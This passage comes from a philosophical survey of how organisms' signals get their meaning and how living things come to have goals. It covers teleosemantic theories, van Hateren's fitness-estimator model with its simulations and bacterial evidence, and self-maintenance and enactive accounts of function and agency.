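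Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, distinguishes two kinds of indeterminacy about what a signal represents. It is "horizontal" when the candidates are different links in the causal path, such as the insect and the light from it, and "vertical" when they are different properties of the same thing. His example is a set of neurons in dragonflies that fire only when a target about one or two degrees across moves in the right direction. Their activity sends the dragonfly after the target, and it catches its prey about 95 per cent of the time. Artiga thinks that Millikan's theory solves the horizontal problem, because a pattern of light on the retina does not explain how the dragonfly got fed. But the theory does not solve the vertical problem. If a dragonfly hunts only mosquitoes, the fact that its prey is a mosquito, nutritious, small enough and not poisonous can each help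 to explain its success.

Nicholas Agar proposed that the frog's signal means "small, dark, moving frog food", which includes all the relevant properties. Artiga objects that an answer can be determinate and still be wrong, borrowing Neander's joke that a theory on which every mental state means "today is Tuesday" would avoid indeterminacy.

Manolo Martínez instead identifies the content with the natural kind that keeps the properties together, which would be something like "fly". Artiga likes this idea but doubts that everything an animal can represent is a natural kind, since redness, for example, may not be. He proposes listing the properties that explain the consumer's success and choosing the one that best explains why the others occur together. Cystic fibrosis explains why the same patients have inflamed lungs and fertility problems, while neither symptom explains the disease. Similarly,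 being a mosquito explains why the dragonfly's target is both small and nutritious, so the neurons represent a mosquito.

This solution is attractive, but it depends on a strong assumption about explanation. Artiga holds that one property explains another regardless of what anyone thinks or wants to know. If the best explanation depended partly on the interests of the person asking for it, a signal's meaning would again depend partly on an observer.

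| Theorist | What settles the meaning | The frog's signal means | Is a frog that snaps at a dark pellet mistaken? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Millikan | what the consumer needed | frog food | yes |
| Papineau | what makes the prey-catching system succeed | flying insect | yes |
| Neander | what selection favoured the eye for responding to | something small, dark and moving | no |
| Agar | all the properties that explain the selection | small, dark, moving food | yes |
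| Martínez | the kind that keeps those properties together | fly | yes |

Some philosophers see no need to choose a single meaning for the frog's signal. Karl Bergman argues that the signal is indeterminate but not meaningless, much like a vague word, and that there are good reasons to think the indeterminacy does not extend to human beliefs. This would also explain why experts still disagree about the frog. The view seems reasonable for an animal that does nothing to distinguish food from small dark things. But it is a problem for a theory whose main purpose was to explain error, because it leaves open whether a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake.

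### The kimu and the place of the goal

Paul Pietroski invented a creature, the kimu, to show what is wrong with letting the consumer's needs determine a signal's meaning. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. These mutants enjoy the state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red sunrise. Their only predators, the snorf, happen to hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutants survive and the mutation spreads.

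On Neander's theory, the brain state means "red". On Millikan's, it means something like "no snorf this way", because only the absence of snorf explains why the state was useful. Pietroski finds Millikan's reading unbelievable, because the kimu alive today may never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one. If someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly go to it.

Millikan accepts the conclusion. She distinguishes the property that causes a signal from the one it represents, and asks how else a tortoise could represent that there is food somewhere, since it cannot see that something is nutritious. Papineau thinks the story misleads us by inviting us to imagine that the kimu have ordinary vision, which they could also use to find apples or avoid blood. If they did, what the state represents would have to suit all these purposes, and might well be redness. But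 if the state only keeps them away from snorf, it is less strange to say that it represents safety.

Neander's theory explains why the kimu approach the flag, while Millikan's explains why approaching red things, which used to keep them alive, now gets them killed. If each account were right for its own purpose, what the state means would depend on what we wanted to explain, which teleosemantics was meant to avoid.

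The theories also disagree about whether the goal helps determine a signal's meaning. In Papineau's formula, the end E partly determines the content, so if the end changes, the meaning can change while the detector stays the same. If red things were ripe fruit and the kimu's ancestors had climbed hills to eat them, the same brain state would mean "fruit". Millikan's theory works similarly, and in Shea's the stabilised outcome serves as the end. On Neander's theory, the benefit explains only why selection kept the detector, so the state would mean "red" in either history.

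Suppose a molecule binds to the bacterium's receptor as sugar does but has no food value. On Millikan's theory, a cell that swims towards it is misled, because the swimming machinery needs food to do its job. On Neander's theory, whether the receptor is wrong depends on exactly what selection favoured it for responding to, not on whether the cell goes hungry.

Only on the consumer theories can information have meaning because of a goal, and even there the goal belongs primarily to a part of the animal. Papineau notes that frogs appear to have no central system that weighs up desires. Separate channels of visual information guide catching prey, avoiding obstacles and jumping away from threats, and brain damage can remove one ability and leave the others. Catching insects is the goal of the prey-catching system, but a further argument is needed to show that it is also a goal of the frog.

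### Whether any of this amounts to content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin accept that selection produces internal states that track the world, guide behaviour and sometimes fail to do so. They deny that such states have content, which they think depends on social practices. A state with content must be able to be true or false, and must present its object in a particular way, as "the morning star" and "the evening star" present the same planet differently. They call the difficulty of explaining how a state could meet these conditions the hard problem of content, and think teleosemantics has no chance of solving it.

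Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, reply that the charge about truth assumes that content is only correlation plus a function. That may be true of Dretske's and Neander's theories, but not of Millikan's. Smoke correlates with fire, but nothing produces smoke for others to use, so smoke is never false. A bee's dance, however, has the job of bearing a certain relation to nectar, because of how dancers and followers evolved. If the nectar is not there, the dance is false, and its falsity explains why the followers fail.

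Mann and Pain deny that a theory of content has to explain different ways of presenting an object. They argue that Millikan can solve the puzzles that led philosophers to posit these ways of presenting things without positing any. This reply works only if her solution does, so it is weaker than their reply about truth. Hutto and Myin agree about how the frog works and that its signals can fail, so if truth were the only issue, the dispute might be merely about words.

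Consumer theories cannot easily accommodate a signal that has always been false, though they allow one to be false nearly all the time, like the eagle call. This is because Millikan requires that past producers sometimes got the mapping right and that this helped their consumers. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, gives a possible example. There may turn out to be no colours, in which case our experiences of colour are always wrong in the same way.

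Tyler Burge has the opposite worry, that teleosemantics attributes content too widely. Millikan's theory arguably implies that all living things have representations, and Shea's that many plants and bacteria do. Burge thinks that talk of representation explains nothing about such simple organisms. Peter Schulte suggests that representation should require a sensory system with constancy mechanisms, which keep track of something like an object's size or colour as the viewing conditions change. That would answer Burge, but it would also mean that a bacterium without such mechanisms doesn't represent sugar, even if its sugar receptor is useful.

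### Does teleosemantics presuppose what it should explain?

A recent objection is about how representation began. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that teleosemantics, like several rival theories, can explain what a state represents only once a system is already organised to use such states. Wu raises the issue because of large language models, but the argument applies equally to the first organisms.

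Wu grants that natural selection does not presuppose representation, and that teleosemantics may be right about what existing representations mean. But not every state with a history of selection counts as a representation. The state must also have the right kind of "downstream use", in which it guides what the organism does. According to Wu, what needed explaining was how a lineage first came to use its states in this way. Saying that the organisation is innate only moves the question back to the evolution of the organism's ancestors.

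Wu answers the natural objection that every explanation has to stop somewhere by arguing that some stopping places are worse than others. Classical geneticists could take genes for granted because they were explaining patterns of inheritance, not genes themselves. But no one could explain how the first replicator appeared by saying that it arose through genetic replication.

How serious this is depends on what "use" means. If it means only that one state regularly causes a helpful movement, then use presupposes no representation. Mann and Pain point out that organisms can exploit natural signs that nothing has produced for them. A cell might respond to a chemical change that happened to accompany food, and selection might then favour variants in which the change tracked food more reliably. Eventually a producer and a consumer would be adapted to each other, and no step would have required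 a state that already meant something.

Wu could object that this describes only a sequence of physical changes, without explaining why the last state counts as a representation. A supporter of Millikan can reply that being a representation consists in having a producer and a consumer with that history. One may reject this answer, but it does not seem circular. Wu's argument has more force against teleosemantics as an account of the richer kind of representation Wu has in mind, in which the system's own organisation registers that a state is wrong. A frog that snaps at a pellet gets no food, but teleosemantics does not require the frog to register that its signal was false.

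## The view that an organism needs an internal estimate of its own fitness

Van Hateren thinks that ordinary selection yields only as-if goals, but that one small addition would yield genuine ones. The addition is a running estimate, kept by the organism, of how well it is likely to survive and reproduce. The organism changes more when the estimate is low. In his view, a high estimate is then a goal of the organism's own. It is surprising that the result could look like the pursuit of a goal, because the estimate affects only the amount of random change, not its direction.

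### How random change can lead somewhere

Imagine blindfolded people walking in random directions around a field that is half grass and half thistles. They take long strides on the thistles and tiny steps on the grass. Before long most of them will be standing on the grass, though none of them knows where it is, because they leave the thistles quickly and the grass slowly.

Van Hateren produced the same effect in a simulated population. He gave one hereditary type in every four a low mutation rate and the others a rate seven times higher. The low-rate types were no fitter than the others. Within ten lifetimes the population had become concentrated in these types, although mutations were as likely to lead away from them as towards them.

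A mutation rate that favoured size for no reason would not last, because lineages that wasted nothing on it would do better, but evolution can sustain a rate that is low when fitness is high. An organism cannot know its exact fitness, since it would have to simulate itself, its rivals and its surroundings. Van Hateren supposes that it instead estimates its fitness by rules of thumb, from signs such as its nutritional state or the presence of toxins. These signs are evidence of whether its present form is working, which gives the organism a reason to vary the size of random changes. It has no basis for choosing their direction, because the signs don't show which mutation would improve it.

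### The equations

The model follows n(h,t), the number of organisms of hereditary type h at time t. The types lie along a line, as body weights do, so neighbouring types are similar. An organism's fitness f is the number of offspring it can expect in a typical lifetime τ. Ordinary evolution by natural selection is then

τ dn/dt = Λ ∗ (f n) − n

The term f n stands for the offspring that each type produces, and −n for the organisms that die. Λ is a bell curve with standard deviation λ. The asterisk stands for convolution, which here means spreading each type's offspring over the neighbouring types in the proportions that the curve gives. So λ is the size of a typical mutation, though van Hateren calls it the mutation rate. The extended equation differs in one place:

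τ dn/dt = Λ(f̂) ∗ (f n) − n

Here f̂ is the organism's estimate of its own fitness, and λ now falls as f̂ rises. In the simulations,

λ = 2.0 × 1.8 / (f̂ + 0.1)

Fitness itself depends on the environment and on crowding:

f = 3 exp(−(h − E)² / 50) exp(−N / 10,000)

E is the type that would do best at that moment, and N is the total number of organisms. If there is no crowding and the estimate is accurate, the formulas give these values:

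| Distance from the best type | Fitness | Size of a typical mutation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 7.1 |
| 15 | 0.03 | 27 |

An organism 15 units from the best type will probably leave no offspring. Any it does leave will differ greatly from it, and most will be no better off. But its line was about to die out anyway, so such large changes risk little, and a descendant that happens to be near the best type can multiply exponentially. The offspring of a well-adapted organism stay close to their parent, which is sensible as long as the environment does not change too fast.

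### Contests between populations

In van Hateren's simulations, the environment E varied unpredictably. Some fluctuations were much shorter than an organism's lifetime of 100 time steps, and others lasted for dozens of lifetimes. The slow fluctuations are essential because a parent's success would not predict its offspring's if every generation faced an unrelated environment. The fast ones are a problem for a population with a fixed mutation rate λ. If λ is too small, the population cannot keep up with sudden shifts in E, but if it is too large, well-adapted types mutate away. A fixed λ of about 2 was close to the best compromise.

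Van Hateren then ran 100 contests, each between a population with a fixed rate and one whose rate varied with estimated fitness. The two started at equal size and shared the same limited environment. The fixed rates ranged from 0.5 to 3.5. When he compared the populations after 300 lifetimes and again after 600, the population with the variable rate had done better in every contest. The ratio of fixed-rate to variable-rate organisms fluctuated but gradually fell towards zero, so the fixed-rate populations were on their way to extinction.

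In the main runs, the estimate equaled true fitness. Van Hateren also tried some errors, such as getting the maximum fitness wrong by 10 per cent, and got similar results. But these errors were fairly small, and making the estimate used none of the organisms' resources. The contests are therefore good evidence that linking mutation to fitness can be an advantage, but weaker evidence that a real organism could make a good enough estimate without using too many resources.

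Because the simulations set f̂ equal to f, their results would be the same if low fitness raised the mutation rate directly, without any estimate. A starving cell, for example, might mutate more because it lacks the energy to repair its DNA, and the simulations cannot distinguish it from a cell that estimates its fitness and raises its mutation rate in response.

### Active causation

Van Hateren calls what happens in the extended model "active causation". A low estimate makes mutations larger, the mutations change the fitness of descendants, and the descendants' estimates then determine the size of the next mutations. After many rounds, the contribution of chance can't be separated from that of the estimate. He contrasts this with clockwork, which only continues what earlier causes began, and with plain noise, which starts new chains of events but doesn't steer them. He calls both passive.

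To show that the estimate has a detectable effect on a lineage, he calculated how much more probable the lineage's sequence of mutations would be under a modulated rate than under a fixed one. Suppose the fixed rate is 2 and low fitness has raised the modulated rate to 4. By his formula, a single mutation at the higher rate will typically favour the modulated hypothesis by a factor of only 2.2, but ten in a row will favour it by more than 3,000. The ratio also typically rose to high values in his simulations as a lineage continued. He concludes that organisms partly determine the direction their lineage takes.

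### From heredity to behaviour

In the hereditary model only descendants change, so it is hard to see what an individual organism is pursuing. Van Hateren therefore added a faster loop, in which an organism varies its behaviour during its lifetime. He uses "behaviour" broadly to include learning and even changes inside a single cell.

*Extensive fitness and human cooperation* (2015) gives the simple example of an animal that inherits a weight but can adjust it by eating more or less. Its fitness depends on how close its weight is to the one the environment favours. In the simulations, a behaviour typically lasted four time steps, so organisms could follow changes in E that were much too fast for heredity. Van Hateren ran another 100 contests between populations with fixed and modulated *behavioural* variability, and the modulated populations again did better in every contest, after both 30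 and 60 lifetimes.

A third version is meant for animals with advanced nervous systems. These animals try out several possible behaviours in an internal simulation before choosing one, and their estimate of their own fitness affects how widely the options vary. Populations of this kind also outcompeted rivals whose variability was fixed. Van Hateren calls their behaviour purposeful, rather than merely goal-directed, because they evaluate the consequences before acting.

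Much of what animals do needs no random search, because they have inherited or learned a response that works. *A Unifying Theory of Biological Function* (van Hateren, 2017) proposes how such responses and random search work together, using the example of a chemical that stops an animal's haemoglobin from carrying oxygen properly. Ordinary control circuits detect the shortage and change the animal's breathing. In his account, the shortage also lowers the animal's estimate of its own fitness, which makes its behaviour more variable in ways that may have nothing to do with breathing. If the animal happens to find a less energetic way of life, the estimate recovers, the variability falls, and the new way of life persists.

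### How an estimate could be about something

Van Hateren (2020), in *Constructing a Naturalistic Theory of Intentionality*, uses the estimator to explain how internal processes can be about things. The estimate is about fitness but fitness is not about the estimate, whereas a correlation is the same in both directions. He argues that this difference arises because the estimate improves an organism's prospects over time only if it resembles fitness, while fitness has the same effects whether or not anything resembles it.

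The estimate described so far is a single number, which is not about food or predators in particular. But fitness depends on many factors, and some of them tend to change together, for example when food becomes scarce or an animal moves to a new habitat. An estimator with a separate part for each such group of factors is easier to correct, because only one part has to change. Van Hateren therefore expects estimators to have evolved parts that each estimate some part of what produces fitness. On this theory, a bacterium's sugar receptor could contribute to a state that is about sugar, provided the cell uses it to estimate its fitness.

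A part of the estimator can be wrong about its target, or its target may not exist. On a dark night, a cow may activate the part of someone's estimator that deals with horses. On the crude causal theory, that part would have to mean "horse or cow in the dark". Van Hateren replies that people can distinguish horses from cows in many other conditions, so one confusion is just a mistake. Only a confusion that persisted in all sorts of conditions would be a reason to change what the parts are about.

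Language extends this to abstract things. A speaker's idea of a tree has two targets, real trees and the way other people use the word "tree". Once public usage can be a target, it can also be the only target, and van Hateren thinks this is how we can refer to the number π. Public usage also makes it possible to say something false, such as calling a hoverfly a wasp, whereas an animal's estimate can only be more or less accurate.

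This theory derives content from the organism's present structure and its expected future success, whereas teleosemantics derives it from past selection. This difference does not obviously solve the indeterminacy problem. A part of the frog's estimator that becomes active when flies are nearby could be estimating the presence of insects, food or small dark things. "Food" seems the best candidate, because flies contribute to the frog's fitness by being nutritious, but this is much the same argument as Millikan's. Van Hateren replies to a similar objection that a good estimator will represent two things separately as soon as it has evidence that they differ, since they might affect fitness differently in future. This is plausible for people, who can investigate, but it does not help much with a frog that cannot tell flies from pellets.

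### The evidence from bacteria

The main biological evidence for the theory is stress-induced mutagenesis, the tendency of cells to mutate more under adverse conditions. In the bacterium *E. coli*, slow growth increases the activity of a protein called RpoS, which reduces the repair of copying errors in DNA and increases production of an enzyme that copies DNA inaccurately. *Growth rate-dependent mutations and phenotypic switching facilitate rapid adaptation* (Grishechkin and Karin, 2026) describes the link between slow growth and faster mutation as well established by experiment. If a mutation allows a strain to grow quickly again, the strain's mutation rate usually falls again. This pattern is close to what van Hateren's equation requires.

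The link also matters in medicine. *Estimating mutation rates under heterogeneous stress responses* reports that several studies have found higher mutation rates in bacteria exposed to antibiotic doses too low to kill them. The review *Resistance potentiators* concludes that stress-induced mutagenesis speeds up the evolution of antibiotic resistance, and mentions proposals to combat resistance by blocking this mutagenesis. Another review, *Bacterial Persister Cells as Evolutionary Catalysts of Antibiotic Resistance*, is more cautious, noting that mutation rates rise under *some* stressful conditions and that most of the resulting mutations are neutral or harmful. The second point is consistent with van Hateren's model, in which most of the heavily mutated offspring also do badly.

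Grishechkin and Karin report that biologists still debate whether cells evolved to mutate more under stress because this helps them, or whether the extra mutations are a by-product of how cells cope with stress. Their own model suggests that the higher mutation rate could be an adaptation. The model resembles van Hateren's, except that organisms vary in several traits at once and the mutation rate depends on growth rate. Simulated populations adapted slowly with a low fixed mutation rate and quickly with a high one, but the high rate then kept pushing them away from the optimum. They adapted quickly and stayed near the optimum when the rate was low during fast growth and rose once growth fell below a threshold.

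In the same model, the success of this strategy depended heavily on how steeply the mutation rate rose, and the best slope differed between environments. When Grishechkin and Karin doubled the strength of selection halfway through a simulation, a population that kept its old slope adapted slowly and accumulated harmful mutations. Populations did better if the slope varied at random from cell to cell, because some cells then had a suitable one. Van Hateren used a single formula, with parameters he chose because they worked well, so his contests don't reveal this sensitivity.

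More importantly, Grishechkin and Karin's model does not require an estimator. They point out that the link could come from regulation by the cell or from a shortage of resources for repairing DNA. Only regulation resembles an estimate. If the shortage explains the link, bacteria lack the feature that is supposed to make their goals genuine, even if the link benefits them. RpoS is some evidence for regulation, but it does not show whether the regulation evolved for this purpose.

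### The evidence within a lifetime

Even if bacteria estimate their fitness to adjust their mutation rates, this directly supports only the hereditary version of the theory. Only the within-lifetime version would give an individual organism goals to pursue, and the evidence for it is thinner. Van Hateren mentions that *E. coli* swims in straight runs broken by random tumbles, in a pattern that depends on nutrients. Nematodes adjust how randomly they turn, and many animals search more widely when a patch of food becomes poor. He also suggests that dopamine may be part of the estimator in animals with brains.

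Van Hateren describes this evidence as circumstantial and accepts that all of it may have other explanations. Most of these examples also involve a response to one thing, usually food, whereas the theory needs a process that combines food, danger, health and everything else into an overall estimate of fitness. He says the existence of this process is a conjecture, and in 2020 he still called it a working hypothesis.

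He thinks nobody is likely to discover such a process by chance, because its only distinctive effect is to change the amount of noise in an organism that is already noisy. But a targeted experiment might find it. The haemoglobin example suggests that a mild oxygen shortage should make an animal's behaviour more random even in ways unrelated to oxygen, and that other threats should do the same in proportion to how much they reduce its fitness. If each threat produced only its own specific response, that would count against the theory.

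### Does modulated randomness make a goal genuine?

Even if the estimator exists, the view's proponents still have to show that a high estimate is the organism's goal and not just another outcome it tends towards. Sand scattered on a vibrating metal plate bounces around where the plate shakes hard and settles where it is still. The grains soon form lines, for the same reason that the blindfolded people end up on the grass. The likelihood test would give a high ratio for the grains too, since the size of their random movements depends on where they are, yet nobody thinks that being on the lines is the sand's goal.

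Van Hateren can reply that a grain of sand contains no estimate of anything. In his theory, the estimate matters because its resemblance to fitness is itself a cause. The estimator's physical parts improve an organism's prospects only if the estimate resembles fitness, and he argues that this resemblance is neither a physical part nor a physical connection. He compares it to the relation between a weather forecast and the weather.

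This seems too strong. A key opens a door only if its shape matches the lock, but we don't regard the match as an additional, non-material cause. Once we have described the metal of the key and the lock, we have explained why the door opens. Similarly, a full physical description of an organism and its surroundings would seem to explain why an accurate estimator helps it and an inaccurate one does not. The resemblance would still be real, and biologists could still need it in their explanations, but that is also true of the selected functions that van Hateren considers insufficient.

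It is also unclear why the randomness should matter. An animal could estimate its fitness and have all the usual inherited and learned responses without the estimate affecting how randomly it behaves. It would still look for food, avoid predators and change its behaviour in familiar ways when things went badly. Van Hateren holds that only the loop through modulated randomness, or a more complex version of it, can produce genuine meaning, so on his view this animal would have no genuine goals. That is hard to believe, because a swallow that migrates by a reliable inherited route seems to have a goal just as much as one that finds its way by trial and error. Randomness may be relevant to whether an animal is *free*, which also concerns van Hateren, but an animal can pursue a goal without being free to abandon it.

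The estimate itself is more promising because it can be wrong, which provides a standard, and because it concerns the whole organism, unlike the function of a heart. This could help with the person addicted to cocaine. The theory of selected functions could not rank the evolved function against the learned one, but an overall estimate could, because it would rise or fall with the effect of cocaine on the person's estimated prospects. If the estimate rose, cocaine would be the person's goal, though a mistaken one. This requires a single overall estimate, and the frog's separate visual channels are a reason to doubt that every animal has one.

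### Whether human aims fit

The estimate is an implicit process spread through the body and brain, so the theory applies even to people who never think about fitness. In practice the estimate would consist of many subgoals, such as finding food and avoiding danger. Van Hateren argues that high fitness must be the overall goal because no other goal would be stable over evolutionary time. But this argument is about what survives in a population over many generations, and an individual may want many other things in the meantime.

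Many human aims have no obvious connection with reproduction. Van Hateren tries to account for some of them by broadening the notion of fitness. Evolutionary biologists already count help given to relatives as contributing to fitness. He proposes that people can also gain fitness by helping unrelated people who behave as they do, or by persuading others to behave that way. A writer who wants strangers to share her opinions might be increasing her fitness in this extended sense.

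Van Hateren tested the idea by letting two populations compete in a model. Organisms in one helped others with the same heredity, while those in the other helped anyone with the same observable characteristics. The second population won all 100 contests, in a typical case within about 40 generations. Behaviour adapts faster than heredity, so more organisms came to share successful characteristics than successful genes, and larger groups gained more from helping. Van Hateren had built this benefit of group size into the model, though, so the contests show that such helping can evolve if the benefit exists, but not that human cooperation came about this way.

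He also allows for goals that do not serve fitness, but thinks they can only be transient because selection or learning will eventually remove them. But a goal that is transient on an evolutionary timescale can last for a person's whole life. A woman might live alone, study mathematics for her own pleasure and want neither children nor followers. On this theory, mathematics can count as her goal because it raises her internal estimate of her fitness, but that estimate is mistaken, since her way of life does nothing for her fitness. She could accept this and carry on, and it is difficult to see what she would have got wrong about her own goals.

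Van Hateren does not claim that human meaning reduces to fitness. He considers a full reduction almost certainly intractable, partly because culture keeps changing what human fitness consists of. This concession is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to test on people, because a broader definition of fitness leaves fewer human aims that could be evidence against the theory.

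## The view that goals come from self-maintenance

Some philosophers and biologists think that a system that must act to go on existing has its own continuation as a goal. A bacterium is such a system because, unlike a stone, it must use energy to replace its proteins as they decay and to keep the right chemicals inside its membrane. On this view, the bacterium needs neither a history of selection nor an internal estimate of its fitness to have goals.

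### Systems that keep up their own conditions

The idea comes partly from the physics of systems that exist only while energy and matter flow through them. *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009) uses the example of a candle flame. The flame keeps the temperature high enough for burning and turns wax into vapour. It also makes the air rise, which draws in oxygen and carries away the waste gases. The burning produces these effects and would stop without them. Mossio and colleagues call this kind of circular dependence "organizational closure".

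This view offers a new answer to Larry Wright's puzzle about how a heart can exist because it pumps. Selectionists appeal to what earlier hearts did. Mossio and colleagues answer that a heart's pumping keeps the body alive, and the living body in turn maintains the heart. They think selectionists leave out something important, because a function that depends only on a trait's ancestors doesn't show what the trait does for the organism now.

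Self-maintenance is also supposed to supply a standard, because a self-maintaining system must behave in certain ways or cease to exist. Its goals are the stable states in which it can exist. This excludes a marble in a bowl, which would still be a marble if it never reached the bottom, and a thermostat, which maintains a room's temperature but does nothing to keep itself in existence.

### When a part has a function

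Mossio and colleagues say that a part has a function if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. The part contributes to maintaining the system's organisation.
2. That organisation helps to produce and maintain the part.
3. The system produces several distinct structures, which contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

The heart meets the first condition because it pumps blood, which carries nutrients and waste and steadies the body's temperature and acidity. It meets the second because the body builds the heart and keeps it alive. It meets the third because the body also has other organs, such as the lungs and kidneys, that do different jobs.

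The same reasoning applies to a bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient. Its receptors and flagella, the rotating filaments that propel it, take it to sugar. The sugar supplies energy and material, which the cell uses to maintain its parts, including the receptors and flagella. The membrane keeps chemicals at suitable concentrations, and the DNA acts as a template for new proteins. The sugar has no function, because the cell does not make it. Mossio and colleagues call such things merely useful, and give oxygen and gravity as examples.

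| | Helps maintain the system | The system maintains it | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working heart | yes | yes | has a function |
| Bacterium's flagella | yes | yes | have a function |
| Sugar | yes | no | useful |
| Heart that cannot pump | no | yes | malfunctioning |

A function does not have to be essential for survival. People who lose their sight can survive, but they have to find new ways to get around and obtain food. The definition also counts more effects as functions than the selectionist one does. Supporting glasses can be a secondary function of the nose, and making a noise can be a secondary function of the heart if the noise helps doctors keep the patient alive.

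The last row of the table presents a difficulty. A heart that cannot pump fails the first condition, so it seems to have no function and therefore cannot malfunction. Mossio and colleagues avoid this by defining functions for types of trait within a class of systems that maintain themselves in a similar way. A failing heart is malfunctioning because hearts keep organisms of that class alive. This is reasonable, but it means that the standard for one person's heart comes partly from other people's hearts. They also accept that how we define the class depends on context. The choice of class may therefore decide whether a part is broken or merely obsolete, because they hold that a trait that has become useless no longer has its old function.

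### What enactive writers add

So far the theory is mainly about parts. Enactivists, who think that minds arise from the activity by which living things sustain themselves, have also applied it to whole agents. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde propose in *Defining Agency* that an agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings, be an active source of its interactions with them, and regulate this activity by its own norms.

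They illustrate these conditions with cases that fall short:

- A gas in a container has no identity of its own, since only the container holds it together.
- A cell may benefit when water passes through its membrane by osmosis, but it isn't doing anything to cause this.
- A kitten benefits when its mother warms it, but the mother is the one acting.
- A person with Parkinson's disease produces their own tremors, but the tremors do not follow any norm of theirs.

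An agent can be an active source without supplying most of the energy. Barandiaran and colleagues count a bird's gliding as action, even though the wind carries the bird and it steers with slight movements of its wings.

On this view, an agent's norms come from what is called precariousness. Each process in a living cell depends on others in the network and would run down if isolated from them, so the cell has to keep doing things that hold it together. The philosopher Hans Jonas wrote of metabolism that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal".

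To be an agent, a precarious system must also be adaptive, which means that it changes how it interacts with its surroundings in ways that help to maintain it. Barandiaran and colleagues take from Di Paolo's earlier work the idea that an action begins when a system senses that things are getting worse and ends when the trend has reversed. For instance, when a bacterium senses that the sugar concentration around it is falling, it tumbles more often and so changes direction. Once the concentration is rising again, it tumbles less. The cell senses only how the concentration changes over time and has no map of the gradient.

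On this view, the receptor's information matters to the bacterium because the cell uses it to avoid falling apart, whereas the stone does not use its temperature this way. Kolchinsky and Wolpert base their definition of semantic information on the same idea and add a mathematical measure of how well a system maintains itself.

In a footnote, Barandiaran and colleagues say that the regulation must involve the whole system. A subsystem that follows a fixed rule even when the agent's state changes is in effect an external constraint on the agent. So they choose as their example a bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism. If its receptors steered it towards sugar regardless of how well fed it was, it would be less clear that the whole cell was pursuing anything.

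### Candle flames and storms

Candle flames and hurricanes also sustain themselves, yet hardly anyone thinks a flame is trying to keep burning. Mossio and colleagues answer this objection with their third condition. They argue that the parts of a flame have no functions because all its ingredients combine to produce a single structure, the flame itself, and only this structure maintains the conditions for burning.

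This reply has two weaknesses. A hurricane draws in moist air near the sea surface and releases much of its heat in a ring of cloud around the eye, and these could be regarded as two structures doing different jobs. More importantly, the reply addresses only functions, not goals. Mossio and colleagues accept that closure alone is enough for norms and for a kind of purpose, and they say that flames have closure. Unless they add another condition, they seem committed to saying that a flame has the goal of continuing to burn, even though none of its parts has a function.

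Adaptivity is a better reply. A flame keeps itself hot, but it does not detect that it is running out of wax and change its behavior in response. In wind, it flickers as any light, moving thing would. A bacterium, however, responds to falling sugar in a way that tends to reverse the fall. The distinction may not be perfectly sharp, since a shrinking flame also burns its wax more slowly. But it explains why we tend to treat flames and bacteria differently, and it does not depend on counting structures.

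López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, argue that the debate has run together several properties:

- *Autonomy*, their term for self-maintenance, requires a system to regenerate the structures that channel its own processes, such as enzymes.
- *Goal-directedness* is the tendency to maintain or reach conditions in which the system can survive.
- *Agency* requires the system to adjust its dealings with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen.
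- *Open-endedness* is the ability to change what counts as surviving, for example by developing new ways to sense and act.

A flame seems to fail the first test because it does not make the wick that carries melted wax to it. The theory includes time because an enzyme works at one rate, decays at another, and has to be replaced before it stops working. López-Díaz and Gershenson say that a system can be autonomous or goal-directed without being an agent, and they do not think that every system gains the four properties in a fixed order.

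López-Díaz and Gershenson think that equating agency with adaptive stability is too permissive, and they count Barandiaran and colleagues among those who do so. This is a little unfair, since *Defining Agency* also requires that the norms come from the system's own organisation. López-Díaz and Gershenson's requirement of anticipation is a real addition, but it may not exclude much, because they mean only that a system uses its present state and traces of its past to influence what happens before a disturbance has fully developed. A bacterium that turns back while sugar is falling, before it starves, would seem to qualify. Their distinctions are still useful here because they allow something to have a goal without being an agent, which might be true of the simplest self-maintaining cells.

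### Reproduction and self-sacrifice

A male's body produces semen, but semen does not help to maintain his body. It helps to produce his offspring, but they did not produce it. So on this view, semen seems to have no function in either the male or his offspring, which is absurd.

In 2006, Craig Delancey proposed solving this problem with two definitions of function, one for parts that sustain an organism and another for parts that reproduce it. Other writers had suggested that semen helps maintain a larger self-maintaining system, such as the species. Delancey objected that it is hard to see how a species is such a system, and a species indeed has no clear boundary or stable form.

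Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological organization and cross-generation functions*, defend a single definition of function. Organisms constantly replace their material, and many change shape greatly as they develop. We still treat an embryo and the later adult as stages of one organisation, because each stage passes its organisation on to the next through a continuous material connection. The three argue that a parent passes its organisation to its offspring in the same way, since some of the parent's material becomes part of the offspring. On their view, parent and offspring therefore make up one self-maintaining organisation that outlasts them both, and semen helps maintain the organisation that produces it.

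This solution is ingenious, but it relies on history again. Consider a young male who has not yet bred. To explain why his semen has a function, a defender must appeal either to offspring that do not exist yet or to his father's semen, which helped to produce him. The second answer resembles the selectionist one. The solution also makes it harder to say whose goal reproduction is. Many salmon die after swimming upstream to spawn. If the journey serves an organisation that includes the salmon and its descendants, it is unclear why reaching the stream should be a goal of the salmon itself.

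Self-sacrifice raises the same problem more sharply. A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies. A defender of the view can say that stinging helps to maintain the colony, which produces more bees that sting. For human cases, a defender can also appeal to self-sustaining networks that are not made of chemical reactions, which Barandiaran and colleagues allow. They mention patterns of brain activity and social habits, and they expect most organisms to contain several such networks. A hunger striker might then be sustaining a political commitment, or a movement, while harming her body. In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk notes that Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions of agency do not mention being alive, and uses the enactive approach to argue that groups can be agents.

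The more kinds of self-sustaining network the theory allows, the harder it is to use the theory to identify which goals are the agent's own. A cocaine habit, like the body, may sustain itself, because taking the drug strengthens the craving that leads to taking it again. The habit and the body would then each have a norm, so the theory would have much the same difficulty with addiction as the theory of selected functions.

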